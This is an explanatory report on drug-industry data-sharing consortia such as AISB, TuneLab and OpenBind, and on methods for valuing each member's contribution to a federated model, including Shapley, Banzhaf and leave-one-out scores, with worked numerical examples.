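A 2025 study at the University of Basel suggests one reason for the gap between public and private tests. When the researchers altered physically important features of complexes, models of this type hardly changed their predictions, apparently because they had memorised much of their training data instead of learning the physics of binding. If tuning on private data works partly in the same way, a partner's structures will help a company most when they resemble the molecules it is working on. The same dataset could then be worth a great deal to one member and almost nothing to another.

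### AISB Bind: from structure to binding strength

A predicted structure shows where a molecule sits, but chemists also need to know how tightly it binds. In September 2026 the AISB Network announced AISB Bind, a project to predict binding strength. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are taking part again, and AstraZeneca has joined them. Astex and Takeda are not among its founding partners. Training is still under way.

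The four companies are contributing three types of data: experimental structures, measurements of how strongly molecules bind or act, and results from high-throughput screening, in which robots quickly test very large numbers of molecules. These differ widely in cost and detail, so a company could supply a million crude screening results more easily than a thousand good structures.

The model also has two uses. In virtual screening, it searches a huge collection of varied molecules for a few that might bind. In lead optimisation, chemists make small changes to a promising molecule and use the model to predict which version binds best. Screening results probably help more with virtual screening, and precise binding measurements with lead optimisation. A company that supplied mostly screening data could therefore look like the biggest contributor or the smallest, depending on which use the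 consortium scored the model on.

Limiting each model to the companies that took part in its project is a simple way to stop outsiders from free riding, but a participant that contributes its worst data still gets the same model as everyone else.

Apheris runs a separate network for predicting how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to drugs, an area where MELLODDY saw some of its largest gains. The network covers more than a million measurements from 710 assays. Apheris says its predictions have become good enough to use in drug projects for 34 combinations of a property and an accuracy measure. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many combinations Apheris tried.

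### TuneLab: free models in return for data

Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025. According to NetEase (网易), Lilly gave eligible small biotechs free access to 18 AI models. In return, the biotechs contribute data to keep improving the models. The exchange uses federated learning.

Lilly's own data cost over $1 billion to produce. A biotech could never generate so much data itself, so it would find the offer attractive. But the cost of producing data is a poor guide to its value for a particular user. For example, a biotech that develops antibodies has little use for a model of how pills dissolve.

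The biotechs get access in exchange for data, and the reported terms don't value each contribution separately. Unless Lilly varies the terms, a biotech that contributes 100 unusual results gets the same access as one that contributes 5,000 routine ones. Bargaining over each dataset would probably cost more than most of them are worth, so a flat exchange may be reasonable. But it weakens the incentive to contribute the best data rather than just enough to qualify.

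Lilly probably risks little by being generous to small biotechs. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's market model, a company with much more data than its partner loses from a free exchange unless the two barely compete. A large drug company and a small biotech working on a different disease often do barely compete. Lilly might even benefit from a biotech's success, because large drug companies often license or buy promising drugs from small ones. The same arrangement between Lilly and another company of its size would be much harder to justify.

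Lilly also gains access to experiments it didn't have to run. *AI制药狂奔之后，突然踩下刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the industry is generally turning towards producing new laboratory data, because public results often contradict one another and every competitor can download them. It says TuneLab has signed up three firms for laboratory work, including GenScript, which makes proteins and genes to order. Robots can run simple laboratory tests by the million, but tests of what a molecule does still need people, who get through only about 300 samples a day.

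The same article offers rare evidence that a large company may hold little of this data. Hackers broke into Novo Nordisk in June 2026 and took 700,000 files, in which the proprietary biochemical training data came to only about 407 megabytes. The hackers may not have found all of it, but the amount they took is about a fifth of the size of a single model update in the AISB project. This helps explain why even a company as large as Lilly would want small biotechs' results.

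There is much less evidence that TuneLab works than that AISB does. NetEase gives no accuracy figures for Lilly's original models or for the improvement from the biotechs' data. A biotech would want to see both, measured on its own molecules. If Lilly's original models account for nearly all of the benefit, the biotechs are exchanging their data for access to Lilly's past work. If their data improves the models a good deal, they are also supplying something of value to Lilly and one another.

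### OpenBind: new data that anyone can use

OpenBind tackles the same shortage of data without asking companies to share. The British government funds the project, which began in June 2025. Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility, leads it with universities including Oxford, Washington and Columbia. According to NetEase (网易), OpenBind aims to produce more than 500,000 protein-ligand structures within five years and publish all of them. That would be about 25 times as many structures as the AISB companies trained on, and about twice as many as the Protein Data Bank holds today.

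*New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes a first release in August 2026 of 717 structures and a fully open-source model, OpenBind-0. The structures are probably the same data that Oxford described as 699 compounds bound to one viral protein, with some compounds appearing in more than one structure. The 717 structures are 0.14% of the target. To reach it, the project would need to average 100,000 structures a year, which depends almost entirely on automation that has not yet been shown to work at that scale.

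Public funding removes most compensation problems. Taxpayers cover the cost of the experiments, nobody has to measure a company's contribution, and the data is meant to be used even by those who contributed nothing. But OpenBind can't completely replace companies' private structures. A public project has good reason to choose proteins that matter to many researchers, whereas a company's private structures show the targets it chose to pursue, including failures it never published.

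OpenBind could nevertheless make the AISB companies' private data less valuable. Their lead depends on data that the public archive lacks, and every open structure of a similar complex narrows that lead. A company that expects OpenBind to succeed has a reason to trade its data now, while competitors still want it. The company could also benefit from the open data, since a better public model would give the next joint project a better starting point.

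OpenBind's structures could also help determine how good AISB-1-Fed is. They are new and public, and OpenBind released them partly to test models like this one. The AISB companies could run their model on them and publish the scores without revealing anything about their own data. The test would be narrow because the structures cover only one viral protein, but outsiders could compare the scores with those of other models.

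### Equal members, a single host and nobody paid by results

AISB distributes power much more evenly than TuneLab. The AISB companies are roughly equal, each with several thousand structures and the same computing equipment. They need one another, and none could easily dictate terms. Apheris, which organises the work, has no drug programmes and so doesn't compete with them. TuneLab's organiser, Lilly, is itself a drug company and owns the models that biotechs join to use. A biotech that leaves may lose access to all 18 models, while Lilly loses only one small dataset.

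Having a single host lets Lilly add biotechs one at a time, whereas the five AISB companies had to prepare and train together. The host can also offer a useful model before anyone else has contributed. However, the biotechs have much less say over how the models develop and on what terms they can use them.

As far as public accounts show, no drug-industry pilot has paid members according to their measured contributions. MELLODDY and AISB gave participants the same shared model, and TuneLab gives access in exchange for data. Apheris says that taking part in a project can involve paying for computing, licences and sponsored research, but these payments cover the cost of running the project and don't compensate one member for having better data than another.

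Equal treatment becomes harder to defend when a new member wants a copy of a model that others have already paid to train.

Measuring each company's contribution would also require more computing. The AISB team has already compared the joint model with models tuned by single companies, which can show how much each company gained from its partners. To measure how much each company gave to the others, the team would need to retrain the joint model without that company. With five members, that means five more runs, each using 64 processors for about a month if the team kept the original schedule.

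## Defining a contributor's share of a joint model's value

To pay its members by results, a consortium needs to measure how much value each member's data added to the model. The number of records a company supplied and the cost of producing them are the easiest figures to collect, but neither measures that value.

Record counts fail to measure a contributor's share because some records are useless or even harmful. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) trained a model to predict who would develop colon cancer, using patient data from 22 health centres in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It scored each centre with the Shapley value, which is defined below. Nottingham's score was noticeably negative, so on average its data made the predictions worse. Payment per record would still have paid the centre. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that Nottingham's patients differed from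 the general population. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer overall, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly.

Costs are also a poor measure of a contributor's share. If two companies have each spent €10 million measuring the same molecules, the model needs only one of the two datasets, but a consortium that refunded costs would pay for both. It would also pay a company more for running an inefficient laboratory. Costs do affect the lowest payment a company will accept, but that matters for bargaining rather than for measuring its share.

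### The value function

The alternative is to start from the model and ask how good it would have been with different members. A coalition is any subset of the contributors, considered as if only they had trained the model. The value function, written v, gives a number to the model each coalition would produce. For example:

v(S) = accuracy of the model trained by coalition S − accuracy of the starting model

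With this definition, the value of an empty coalition is 0. A value defined this way depends on the training method, the performance measure and everyone else's data, so Ghorbani and Zou stress that it is not a universal price for the data.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, improve a public model that is right 70% of the time on a shared test set. B and C hold overlapping data. The values, in percentage points of accuracy gained, are:

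| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 6 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

A's data alone would raise accuracy to 76%, and all three companies' data together would raise it to 79%. B's or C's data alone would add 4 points, and so would both together, because either one makes the other redundant. Whichever of the two joins A first adds 3 points, and the other then adds nothing.

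When company i joins coalition S, the value it adds, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is its marginal contribution. The three scores below are averages of a company's marginal contributions and differ only in how much weight they give each coalition.

### Leave-one-out: what the group would lose

The leave-one-out score is the value lost when one contributor is removed from the full group, N:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

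Without A, the model's value falls from 9 to 4, so A scores 5. Without B it stays at 9, because C remains, so B scores 0. C scores 0 for the same reason.

These scores correctly measure only what the consortium loses when one company leaves and the others stay. If C is certain to stay, the consortium loses nothing when B leaves, so it has no reason to pay B to remain. But if B and C both leave, the value falls to 6. Their data is therefore worth 3 points to A, and leave-one-out credits neither of them with any of it. The scores add up to only 5 of the model's 9 points. The method does take little computation, since it needs just one extra model per company.

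### The Shapley value: averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different score, now called the Shapley value, in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). It is the value a contributor adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the group could have been assembled. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data under the name Data Shapley.

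Three companies can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 32 | 11 | 11 |
| Average | 5.33 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The same score can be written as a sum over coalitions. With n companies,

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|)

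where the sum runs over every coalition S that excludes company i, and |S| is the number of companies in S. The binomial coefficient, (n−1 choose |S|), counts the coalitions of that size that exclude i. Dividing by it gives the average marginal contribution for each size, and the factor 1/n then averages over the sizes. A adds 6 to the empty coalition, an average of 5 to one company and 5 to two companies, so its score is (6 + 5 + 5)/3 = 5.33. For B, the calculation is (4 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 1.83.

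The definition printed by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues multiplies by the binomial coefficient instead of dividing by it. This is evidently a misprint, because it would give A a score of 10.33, more than the whole model is worth. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with that paper, gives the correct formula.

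The Shapley value fixes both faults of leave-one-out in this example by distributing all 9 points and giving B and C equal credit for the data they both hold. However, much of that credit is based on consortia that never existed, such as one in which B trained alone.

B's score also depends heavily on C. If only A and B had formed the consortium, B would have scored 3.5. C's arrival cuts that to 1.83, although B's data is exactly the same. This makes sense as a measure of scarcity, but it gives B a reason to keep C out. (Deliberate copying raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

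A might object too, because its score of 5.33 is lower than the 6 points it could have gained alone. But if A receives the joint model, it gains 9 points of accuracy whatever its score. The score can help the members decide how to divide a payment, but not whether A was right to join.

The main practical difficulty is that an exact calculation needs a model for every coalition, which means 7 models for three companies, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. The five AISB companies already have six of their 31, the joint model and one tuned on each company's data, so they would need 25 more training runs. In practice, consortia would have to use approximations.

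### The Banzhaf value: counting every coalition equally

The Banzhaf value dates from the 1960s, when the lawyer John Banzhaf used it to measure influence in voting systems where some members have more votes than others. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, adapted it to training data. It is the plain average of a company's marginal contributions to all coalitions of the other companies:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

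With three companies, there are four such coalitions. A scores (6 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 5.25, and B and C each score (4 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley | 5.33 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 9 |
| Banzhaf | 5.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 8.75 |

The Banzhaf value accounts for the overlapping data much as the Shapley value does, but it leaves a quarter of a point unassigned. A consortium dividing money would have to scale the scores up to 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8.

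The argument for the Banzhaf value is that it withstands noise better than leave-one-out or the Shapley value. Training a neural network involves chance, so training twice on the same data gives slightly different accuracies. Wang and Jia scored individual images five times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and checked whether the images ranked in the same order each time. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, leave-one-out reached about 0.001 and Shapley 0.038, so their rankings were almost pure chance, while Banzhaf reached 0.856.

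That result probably exaggerates the problem for a consortium. One image hardly changes a model, so noise can easily hide its effect, but a company's whole dataset should have a much larger effect. Wang and Jia also prove that Banzhaf has the largest safety margin of any score of this type. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the value function that could reverse the ranking of two clearly different contributors. With three companies, Shapley and Banzhaf have the same margin, because they always put the same distance between any two members (3.5 points between A and B here). With five companies, Wang and Jia's formulas give Shapley a margin 2.4 times that of leave-one-out and Banzhaf 2.8 times. With ten, the multiples are 5.8 and 16. A consortium of five would therefore gain little by switching from Shapley to Banzhaf, and its scores would no longer add up to the model's value.

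### Is the Shapley value "the fair" rule?

Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, calls the Shapley value the only "fair" way to allocate rewards according to its axioms, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) attributes its rapid spread to the same uniqueness. The claim rests on a mathematical proof that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions:

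- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the full group's model.
- **Symmetry:** two companies that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Null player:** a company that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if the value function is the sum of two others, such as results on two tests, each company's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

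The proof is sound, but a company that rejects one of its conditions has no reason to accept the conclusion. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf satisfy every condition except efficiency. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out all the scores that remain when efficiency is dropped and called them semivalues. They considered efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but not for describing a player's prospects in a game. Wang and Jia report a similar view in machine learning, where accuracy often has no direct link to money and many users need only a ranking. A consortium can ignore efficiency when it is looking for faulty data, but not when it is dividing licence income, because it then has to assign every euro to somebody.

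Linearity requires scores to add up across tests. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues think it matters little in federated learning because the companies' contributions interact and don't add up. This objection seems to misread the condition, which doesn't require data to add up across companies. It doesn't in the example above, where 6 + 4 + 4 is 14 and the joint model is worth 9. Ghorbani and Zou defend linearity on the grounds that most performance measures are sums over individual test cases. That is true of accuracy but not of AUC-PR, MELLODDY's main measure, which depends on how the whole list of molecules is ranked. In any case, the Shapley value can also be derived without linearity, from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that a company's score depends only on its own marginal contributions.

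Symmetry is easier to dispute. Suppose B helped to found the consortium and C joined years later with much the same data. B might argue that C contributed nothing new and should get nothing. If the members average only over the three orders in which B comes before C, the scores become 5.33 for A, 3.67 for B and 0 for C, which still add up to 9. C could reply that its data is just as good and that only the date differs. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric form of Data Shapley for markets in AI models. Whether founders deserve more depends on what the members want to reward, which can't be settled mathematically.

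Even the null-player condition could cause an argument. A company whose data turns out to be worthless may still have spent months preparing it in good faith, at the consortium's request. The members might decide to cover its costs, but they would have to do so separately from the score.

### The choice of test and metric

All four conditions take the value function as given. Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that these conditions guarantee equal treatment within one game but establish little about whether the whole process is fair. Several value functions may be equally defensible and lead to the same finished model, yet divide the credit differently.

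One such choice is how to value small coalitions, since a training method that works on all the data may fail on a fraction of it. A company could switch to a simpler model for these coalitions or treat them as worth nothing. opendataval, a software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default, whatever the dataset. If A, B and C decided that no single company had enough data to train a usable model, they would set v(A), v(B) and v(C) to 0. The Shapley values would then be 4.67 for A and 2.17 each for B and C.

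They could also value the model by whether it can be sold. If a buyer would pay only for a gain of at least 9 points, every coalition below that is worth 0, and A's score rises to 6 while B and C get 1.5 each. The finished model is identical in all three cases. If each point stood for €1 million of income, A's share would range from €4.67 million to €6 million, depending on a decision unrelated to its data. Whoever makes that decision can therefore favour one member.

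The choice of performance measure also affects how records rank. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) scored the records in eight public datasets by accuracy and again by F1, which combines precision and recall. It compared the two rankings using a coefficient that is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. For the Shapley value, the coefficient ranged from 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset to −0.47 on a credit dataset, where records that ranked high by one measure tended to rank low by the other. Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely on seven of the eight datasets, with coefficients from 0.40 to 0.99.

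These scores were for single records, and much of the disagreement may cancel out when thousands of records belong to one company. But a consortium has only a few members, so one reversal in their ranking could move a lot of money. Diehl and Wilson note that a careful analyst can repeat the calculation with other models and test sets, though few do, because even one calculation takes a lot of computation. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) argues for openness about how data values are produced. A consortium's most useful precaution is probably to fix the value function in the contract, before anyone knows who would gain from each version.

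Even with a fixed value function, a member's score depends partly on chance if members supply only samples of their data. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) give the example of hospitals that release 500 random patient records per request, so a hospital's score changes from batch to batch. They propose calculating the score's average and variance so that a buyer can distinguish a reliably useful supplier from one that scored well by chance.

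### Contributions to qualities other than accuracy

Accuracy is only one thing a consortium may want from its model. Pejo scored contributors on three others as well:

- **Fairness:** whether the model gives a particular answer equally often for two groups, such as men and women.
- **Reliability:** how often a prediction stays the same when random noise is added to the input.
- **Resilience:** how often a correct prediction survives a deliberate attempt to change it by altering the input slightly.

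The experiments used census records, small photographs and film reviews, divided among 4 or 20 simulated participants. The participants held similar data in some runs and unevenly split data in others. Pejo trained each model for ten rounds, repeated every experiment five times and approximated the Shapley values. The film reviews had no groups to compare, so they received no fairness score.

With 20 participants, the accuracy scores had almost no relation to the others, and every correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1. With 4 participants, the correlations ranged from −0.386 to 0.306. Pejo describes the values outside ±0.1 as a few exceptions, but they make up 11 of the 32 correlations, all with 4 participants. Chance can easily change a ranking of four, so these larger values may not mean much.

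Some of the near-zero correlations are also weak evidence that accuracy and resilience are unrelated. When participants hold similar data, their scores differ mainly by chance, and chance differences would be uncorrelated even if accuracy and resilience were closely linked. The uneven splits are a better test, and their results depended heavily on the scoring method. For photographs split unevenly among 20 participants, the correlation between accuracy and resilience was −0.031 with the Shapley approximation but −0.55 with leave-one-out. Under leave-one-out, the participants who did most for accuracy tended to make the model easier to fool.

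Participants with high accuracy scores did not reliably help in other respects. If a consortium cares about several qualities, linearity gives it a simple way to combine them. It can take a weighted average of each company's scores, with, say, 70% for accuracy and 30% for reliability. The members would still have to agree on the weights, and each would have reason to favor the quality on which it scored best.

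### Data that matters to only one member

Measuring contributions on a shared test set can undervalue data that one member badly needs. Suppose the test set has 1,000 molecules, and 20 of them belong to a rare family that only one company works on. A partner's data raises the number of correct predictions in that family from 10 to 18. Accuracy in the family rises from 50% to 90%, which might decide whether the company continues a drug project. Accuracy on the whole test set rises by only 0.8 percentage points, the same as if routine data had corrected predictions for 8 of the other 980 molecules. If the test set contained no molecules from the family, it would not measure this improvement at all.

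The Nottingham result may be an example of this. Nottingham's data scored badly on a test drawn from patients across the country, but it might have scored well on one drawn from Nottingham's own patients. Ghorbani and Zou show that their method can score the same data against a different target population.

Companies can avoid hiding such contributions by giving each member its own test set. For accuracy, and for any other measure that averages over test cases, linearity means that a company's score on the combined test is a weighted average of its scores on the separate ones:

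φᵢ(v) = Σₘ wₘ · φᵢ(vₘ)

Here vₘ is the value function based on member *m*'s test set, and wₘ is that member's share of all test cases. The separate scores show who helped whom and how much influence each member has over the total. A member that supplies 2% of the test cases, for example, determines 2% of everyone's score.

The combined score can also be too generous. On a test like AISB's, which used projects that the members were unlikely to share, the training structures that help a company most may be its own. The company would then get credit under the Shapley value for improving predictions that only it needs, which it could have done without partners. Leaving each company's own test set out of its score would measure only what it gave to others. However, the scores would no longer add up to the value of the joint model, so the consortium would lose efficiency, the condition that made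 the Shapley value attractive for dividing money.

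## Estimating contributions during real training

Computing exact Shapley scores for n companies requires training 2ⁿ − 1 models, or 1,023 for ten companies. At the AISB project's pace of about a month per model, training them one after another would take about 85 years. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives a higher figure for ten contributors, 10! (about 3.6 million) retrainings, but it counts every order of joining separately, even though many orders pass through the same coalitions.

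The second obstacle that paper lists is that the contributors must agree on a test set. Researchers have made much more progress on the first.

### Sampling orders

The oldest shortcut is to try only some of the orders. Jia and Pei set out the standard formula, which averages over k orders drawn at random:

estimated φ(i) = (1/k) · Σⱼ [v(Pⱼ ∪ {i}) − v(Pⱼ)]

where Pⱼ is the set of companies ahead of company i in the j-th order. Suppose the consortium of A, B and C draws the orders A, B, C and C, A, B. A adds 6 points and then 5, B adds 3 and then 0, and C adds 0 and then 4. The estimates are 5.5, 1.5 and 2, against exact scores of 5.33, 1.83 and 1.83. They still add up to 9, because every order distributes the whole value, but chance has separated B and C, whose data is equally useful. The error also shrinks slowly. B adds anything from 0 to 4 points depending on the order, so its estimate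 has a standard error of about 1.3 points after two orders and still 0.19 after 100.

Sampling saves the most when there are many contributors. If ten companies sampled 50 orders, they would need at most 361 models, about 35% of the total. With five companies, a dozen orders would cover most of the coalitions.

### Rebuilding models from stored updates

A bigger saving comes from not training the coalition models at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, describe how a server can store each company's update and combine only those of the coalition it wants to value:

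M(S) = M + Σ (nᵢ / n(S)) · Δᵢ

M is the shared model at the start of the round, Δᵢ is the update from company i, nᵢ is its number of records and n(S) is the total for coalition S. The sum runs over the members of S. In the earlier example with one parameter, the shared value was 2.0, and X and Y sent updates of +0.4 and −0.4. The rebuilt parameter is therefore 2.4 for X alone, 1.6 for Y alone and 2.2 for both. The server tests each version, calculates that round's Shapley values and adds them up over all rounds, with no extra work for the companies.

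The result is an approximation, because from the second round onwards every company starts from a model that everyone's data has already improved. In round 50, the model rebuilt for "X alone" contains 49 rounds of Y's influence. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues checked how much this matters by training a model from scratch for every possible coalition among nine simulated participants. The two methods ranked the participants almost identically on four image collections, with correlations of 0.966 to 0.996. This strongly supports the approximation for images, but a large protein model might behave differently.

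### GTG-Shapley's three savings

The server still has to test every rebuilt model. When Liu and colleagues timed an earlier method on handwritten digits with ten participants, these tests took about 98.5% of the scoring time. GTG-Shapley reduces their number in three ways:

1. It skips any round in which the shared model barely improved, and everyone scores zero for that round.
2. Within a round, it works through an order of companies and stops once the coalition's model is nearly as good as the full group's. The companies further down that order get zero for it.
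3. It rotates the companies through the first few places and fills the other places at random. The first companies in an order tend to add the most, so a company that rarely came first by chance would get too low a score.

The second saving can take credit from companies with overlapping data. Suppose the software stops whenever the remaining gap is below 3.5 points. In the two orders that start with A, the value reaches 6 of 9 points once A is added, so the software stops and nobody gets the 3 points that B or C would have added. Averaged over all six orders, A keeps its 5.33 points, but B and C fall from 1.83 to 1.33 each. The cut-off therefore has to be much smaller than any amount the members would argue about.

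Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley with the digits divided among the participants in five ways. In four of the tests, its estimates stayed within 0.01 of the exact scores, or one percentage point of accuracy. The error was larger in the fifth, where each participant held mostly two of the ten digits, and this is the test that most resembles drug companies with different specialities. GTG-Shapley still outperformed the competing methods there. When all participants had the same mix of digits, it was 7.4 times as fast as the next-fastest method.

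### Faster scores for larger groups

*Rewarding the Heroes* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents hierarchical gradient-based Shapley (HGS-Shapley), a method for much larger federations. It compresses each update to one or two thousand numbers and sorts the n participants into about √n groups with similar updates. It then estimates a Shapley value for each group from 50 random orders and divides that value among the group's members. Members whose updates most reduce errors on the server's test data receive more, and those whose updates would increase errors receive nothing.

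For 16 participants sharing a collection of small photographs, the results were:

| Method | Rank correlation with exact scores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1 | 18,500 seconds |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.810 | 12.4 seconds |
| HGS-Shapley | 0.985 | 0.5 seconds |

The exact calculation took about 0.28 seconds per coalition, far too short to train a model, so it evidently used rebuilt models as well. With chest X-rays divided among 100 simulated hospitals, HGS-Shapley took 14 seconds and had a rank correlation of 0.965, while sampling 10,000 orders took over five hours.

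A drug consortium of five companies would gain little from this speed, because it has only 31 rebuilt models to test. Grouping would also be a disadvantage, because five companies would form about two groups, and most of the result would depend on the final division within groups, which does not use Shapley values. If the software puts B and C in one group, A gets 5.5 points and the group gets 3.5, close to the exact scores. But that final division is exponential. At Cheng and colleagues' settings, if two members' alignment with the test data differs by 0.25, one receives about 148 times the other's reward. A difference of just 0.05 between B and C would split their 3.5 points into 2.56 and 0.94. The method also did badly when participants' data was similar, with a rank correlation of only 0.45.

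### Scores that change from run to run

Even an exactly calculated score can be unreliable if another training run would have produced a different one. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) compared more than 20,000 runs with three or five participants and found that changing the rule for averaging updates could shift one participant's share by up to half of the total reward. They used each participant's share of the data as the correct answer, which is reasonable when the data differs only in amount. When participants held nearly equal amounts, an equal split came closer to that answer than any of the calculated scores. Companies of similar size may therefore do better to split the money equally than to pay for noisy scores.

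*FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, treats the scores from one run as a noisy measurement and averages the scores from many runs. In every round, the server picks one of five averaging rules at random. The team compared 30 such runs with eight runs that each used one fixed rule, and repeated this in 324 scenarios. The scores from the random runs varied less in 94% of the scenarios, and their average was closer to the participants' data shares in 85%. For small photographs split almost evenly among three participants, the standard deviation of a participant's share fell from 0.057 to 0.005, or from about €510,000 to €45,000 on €9 million of income.

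The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the eight fixed rules include Krum and the random mix does not. Krum discards updates that differ too much from the rest, and it had produced by far the worst scores in the 2024 experiments. The extra runs are also slow. At AISB's pace, 30 of them would take two and a half years, so a consortium would have to use a much smaller model and hope that its scores carried over to the large one.

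### What secure aggregation leaves visible

All these methods require the server to see each company's update, which secure aggregation hides.

The companies can see a little more. After a round, everyone knows the old model, M₀, and the new one, M. Company i also knows its own update, Uᵢ, so it can build two further models:

- M₀ + Uᵢ, as if only company i had taken part in the round
- M − Uᵢ, as if everyone except company i had taken part

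Together, the n members can therefore value 2n + 2 coalitions, including the empty one. That is 12 of the 32 possible coalitions for five companies, but only 22 of 1,024 for ten.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues review several earlier ways around the problem. One reveals the sums for selected subgroups, but this hides each company among fewer others. Another relies on selecting participants at random in each round, whereas a consortium normally includes everyone. Encrypted calculation on several servers takes much more computing, and adding noise to the updates makes the scores less accurate. Leave-one-out needs only M and M − Uᵢ, so it works with secure aggregation, but it gives no credit for data that two members share.

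### Fair-Private: each member reports its own value

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores that use only the visible models. The first, Fair-Private, averages what a company adds to the full group with what it adds to the starting model:

α(i) = ½ · {[v(M) − v(M − Uᵢ)] + [v(M₀ + Uᵢ) − v(M₀)]}

FP(i) = v(M) · α(i) / Σⱼ α(j)

The second line scales the scores so that they add up to the value of the joint model. Suppose A, B and C train for a single round, with the coalition values from the running example. A adds 5 points to the full group and 6 to the starting model, so its α is 5.5. B and C each add 0 to the full group and 4 to the starting model, so each has an α of 2. These sum to 9.5. Scaling them to sum to 9 gives 5.21 for A and 1.89 each for B and C, very close to the Shapley values.

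With only three companies, the server could calculate exact Shapley values from the same reports, without this approximation, because the eight visible coalitions are the only ones possible. With four or more companies, some coalitions remain hidden.

The weakness is that only company i can calculate v(M − Uᵢ) and v(M₀ + Uᵢ), so the company's payment depends on figures that it reports itself and the server cannot check.

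### Everybody-Else: the other members' reports decide

The second score, Everybody-Else, calculates a company's score from the other members' reports:

β(i) = Σ [v(M) − v(M₀ + Uⱼ)] / (n − 1)²

γ(i) = Σ [v(M − Uⱼ) − v(M₀)] / (n − 1)²

Both sums run over every company j except i. The score is the average of β and γ, again scaled so that the companies' scores add up to v(M). Company i belongs to every group whose value these terms measure, while each other company is missing from one of those groups.

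For A, the value that the others add to B alone and to C alone is 5 points each, so β is 10/4 = 2.5. The coalitions without B and without C are worth 9 each, so γ is 18/4 = 4.5, and the average is 3.5. The same calculation gives 2.625 for B and for C. Scaling the total from 8.75 to 9 produces the last row of this table:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5.33 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 0 | 0 |
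| Fair-Private | 5.21 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Everybody-Else | 3.60 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

A can no longer raise its score by exaggerating, but it loses almost a third of its payment even if everyone is honest, because the formula shrinks the differences between members. Before the final scaling, the gap between two members' scores equals the gap between their α values divided by (n − 1)². The divisor is 4 for three companies, 16 for five and 81 for ten, so a large consortium splits the payment almost equally.

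Everybody-Else also pays members that add nothing, so it is a poor way to set payments, though a reasonable way to rank members. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which three companies contribute 0, 1 and 2 points to a model worth 3. The first company still receives 0.75 points, a quarter of the total. They consider this a small drawback in return for resistance to manipulation, because free riders can disguise themselves by sending random noise anyway. But the problem worsens as the group grows. If ten companies' contributions simply add up, one that contributes nothing gets 9.9% of the money, against 10% in an equal split.

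The experiments mostly tested rankings. They used photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of tissue, brain scans and a general collection of small photographs, each divided unevenly among nine simulated participants. Scores from the tenth round of training had the following rank correlations with Shapley values from models trained from scratch:

| Score | Lowest of the four collections | Highest |
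|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Fair-Private | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The last two rows are almost the same, as expected, because both scores rank honest members by their α values. In a separate comparison, both scores matched Shapley values from rebuilt models more closely with six participants (0.94 to 0.98) than with fifteen (0.84 to 0.87). They were also less accurate in the fifth round than in the fifteenth, which matters because models usually improve most in the early rounds.

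### Who supplies the test data

A company learns most by testing a model on the molecules it is working on now, which are also the ones it most wants to hide from competitors. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that every participant holds the same test set. With secure aggregation, the companies need the test data because they cannot safely send their models elsewhere for testing. If company i sent a rival M − Uᵢ, the joint model without its own contribution, the rival could subtract it from M and recover Uᵢ. A member can therefore use secret test data to measure how much the joint model has improved, but not to find out whose data improved it.

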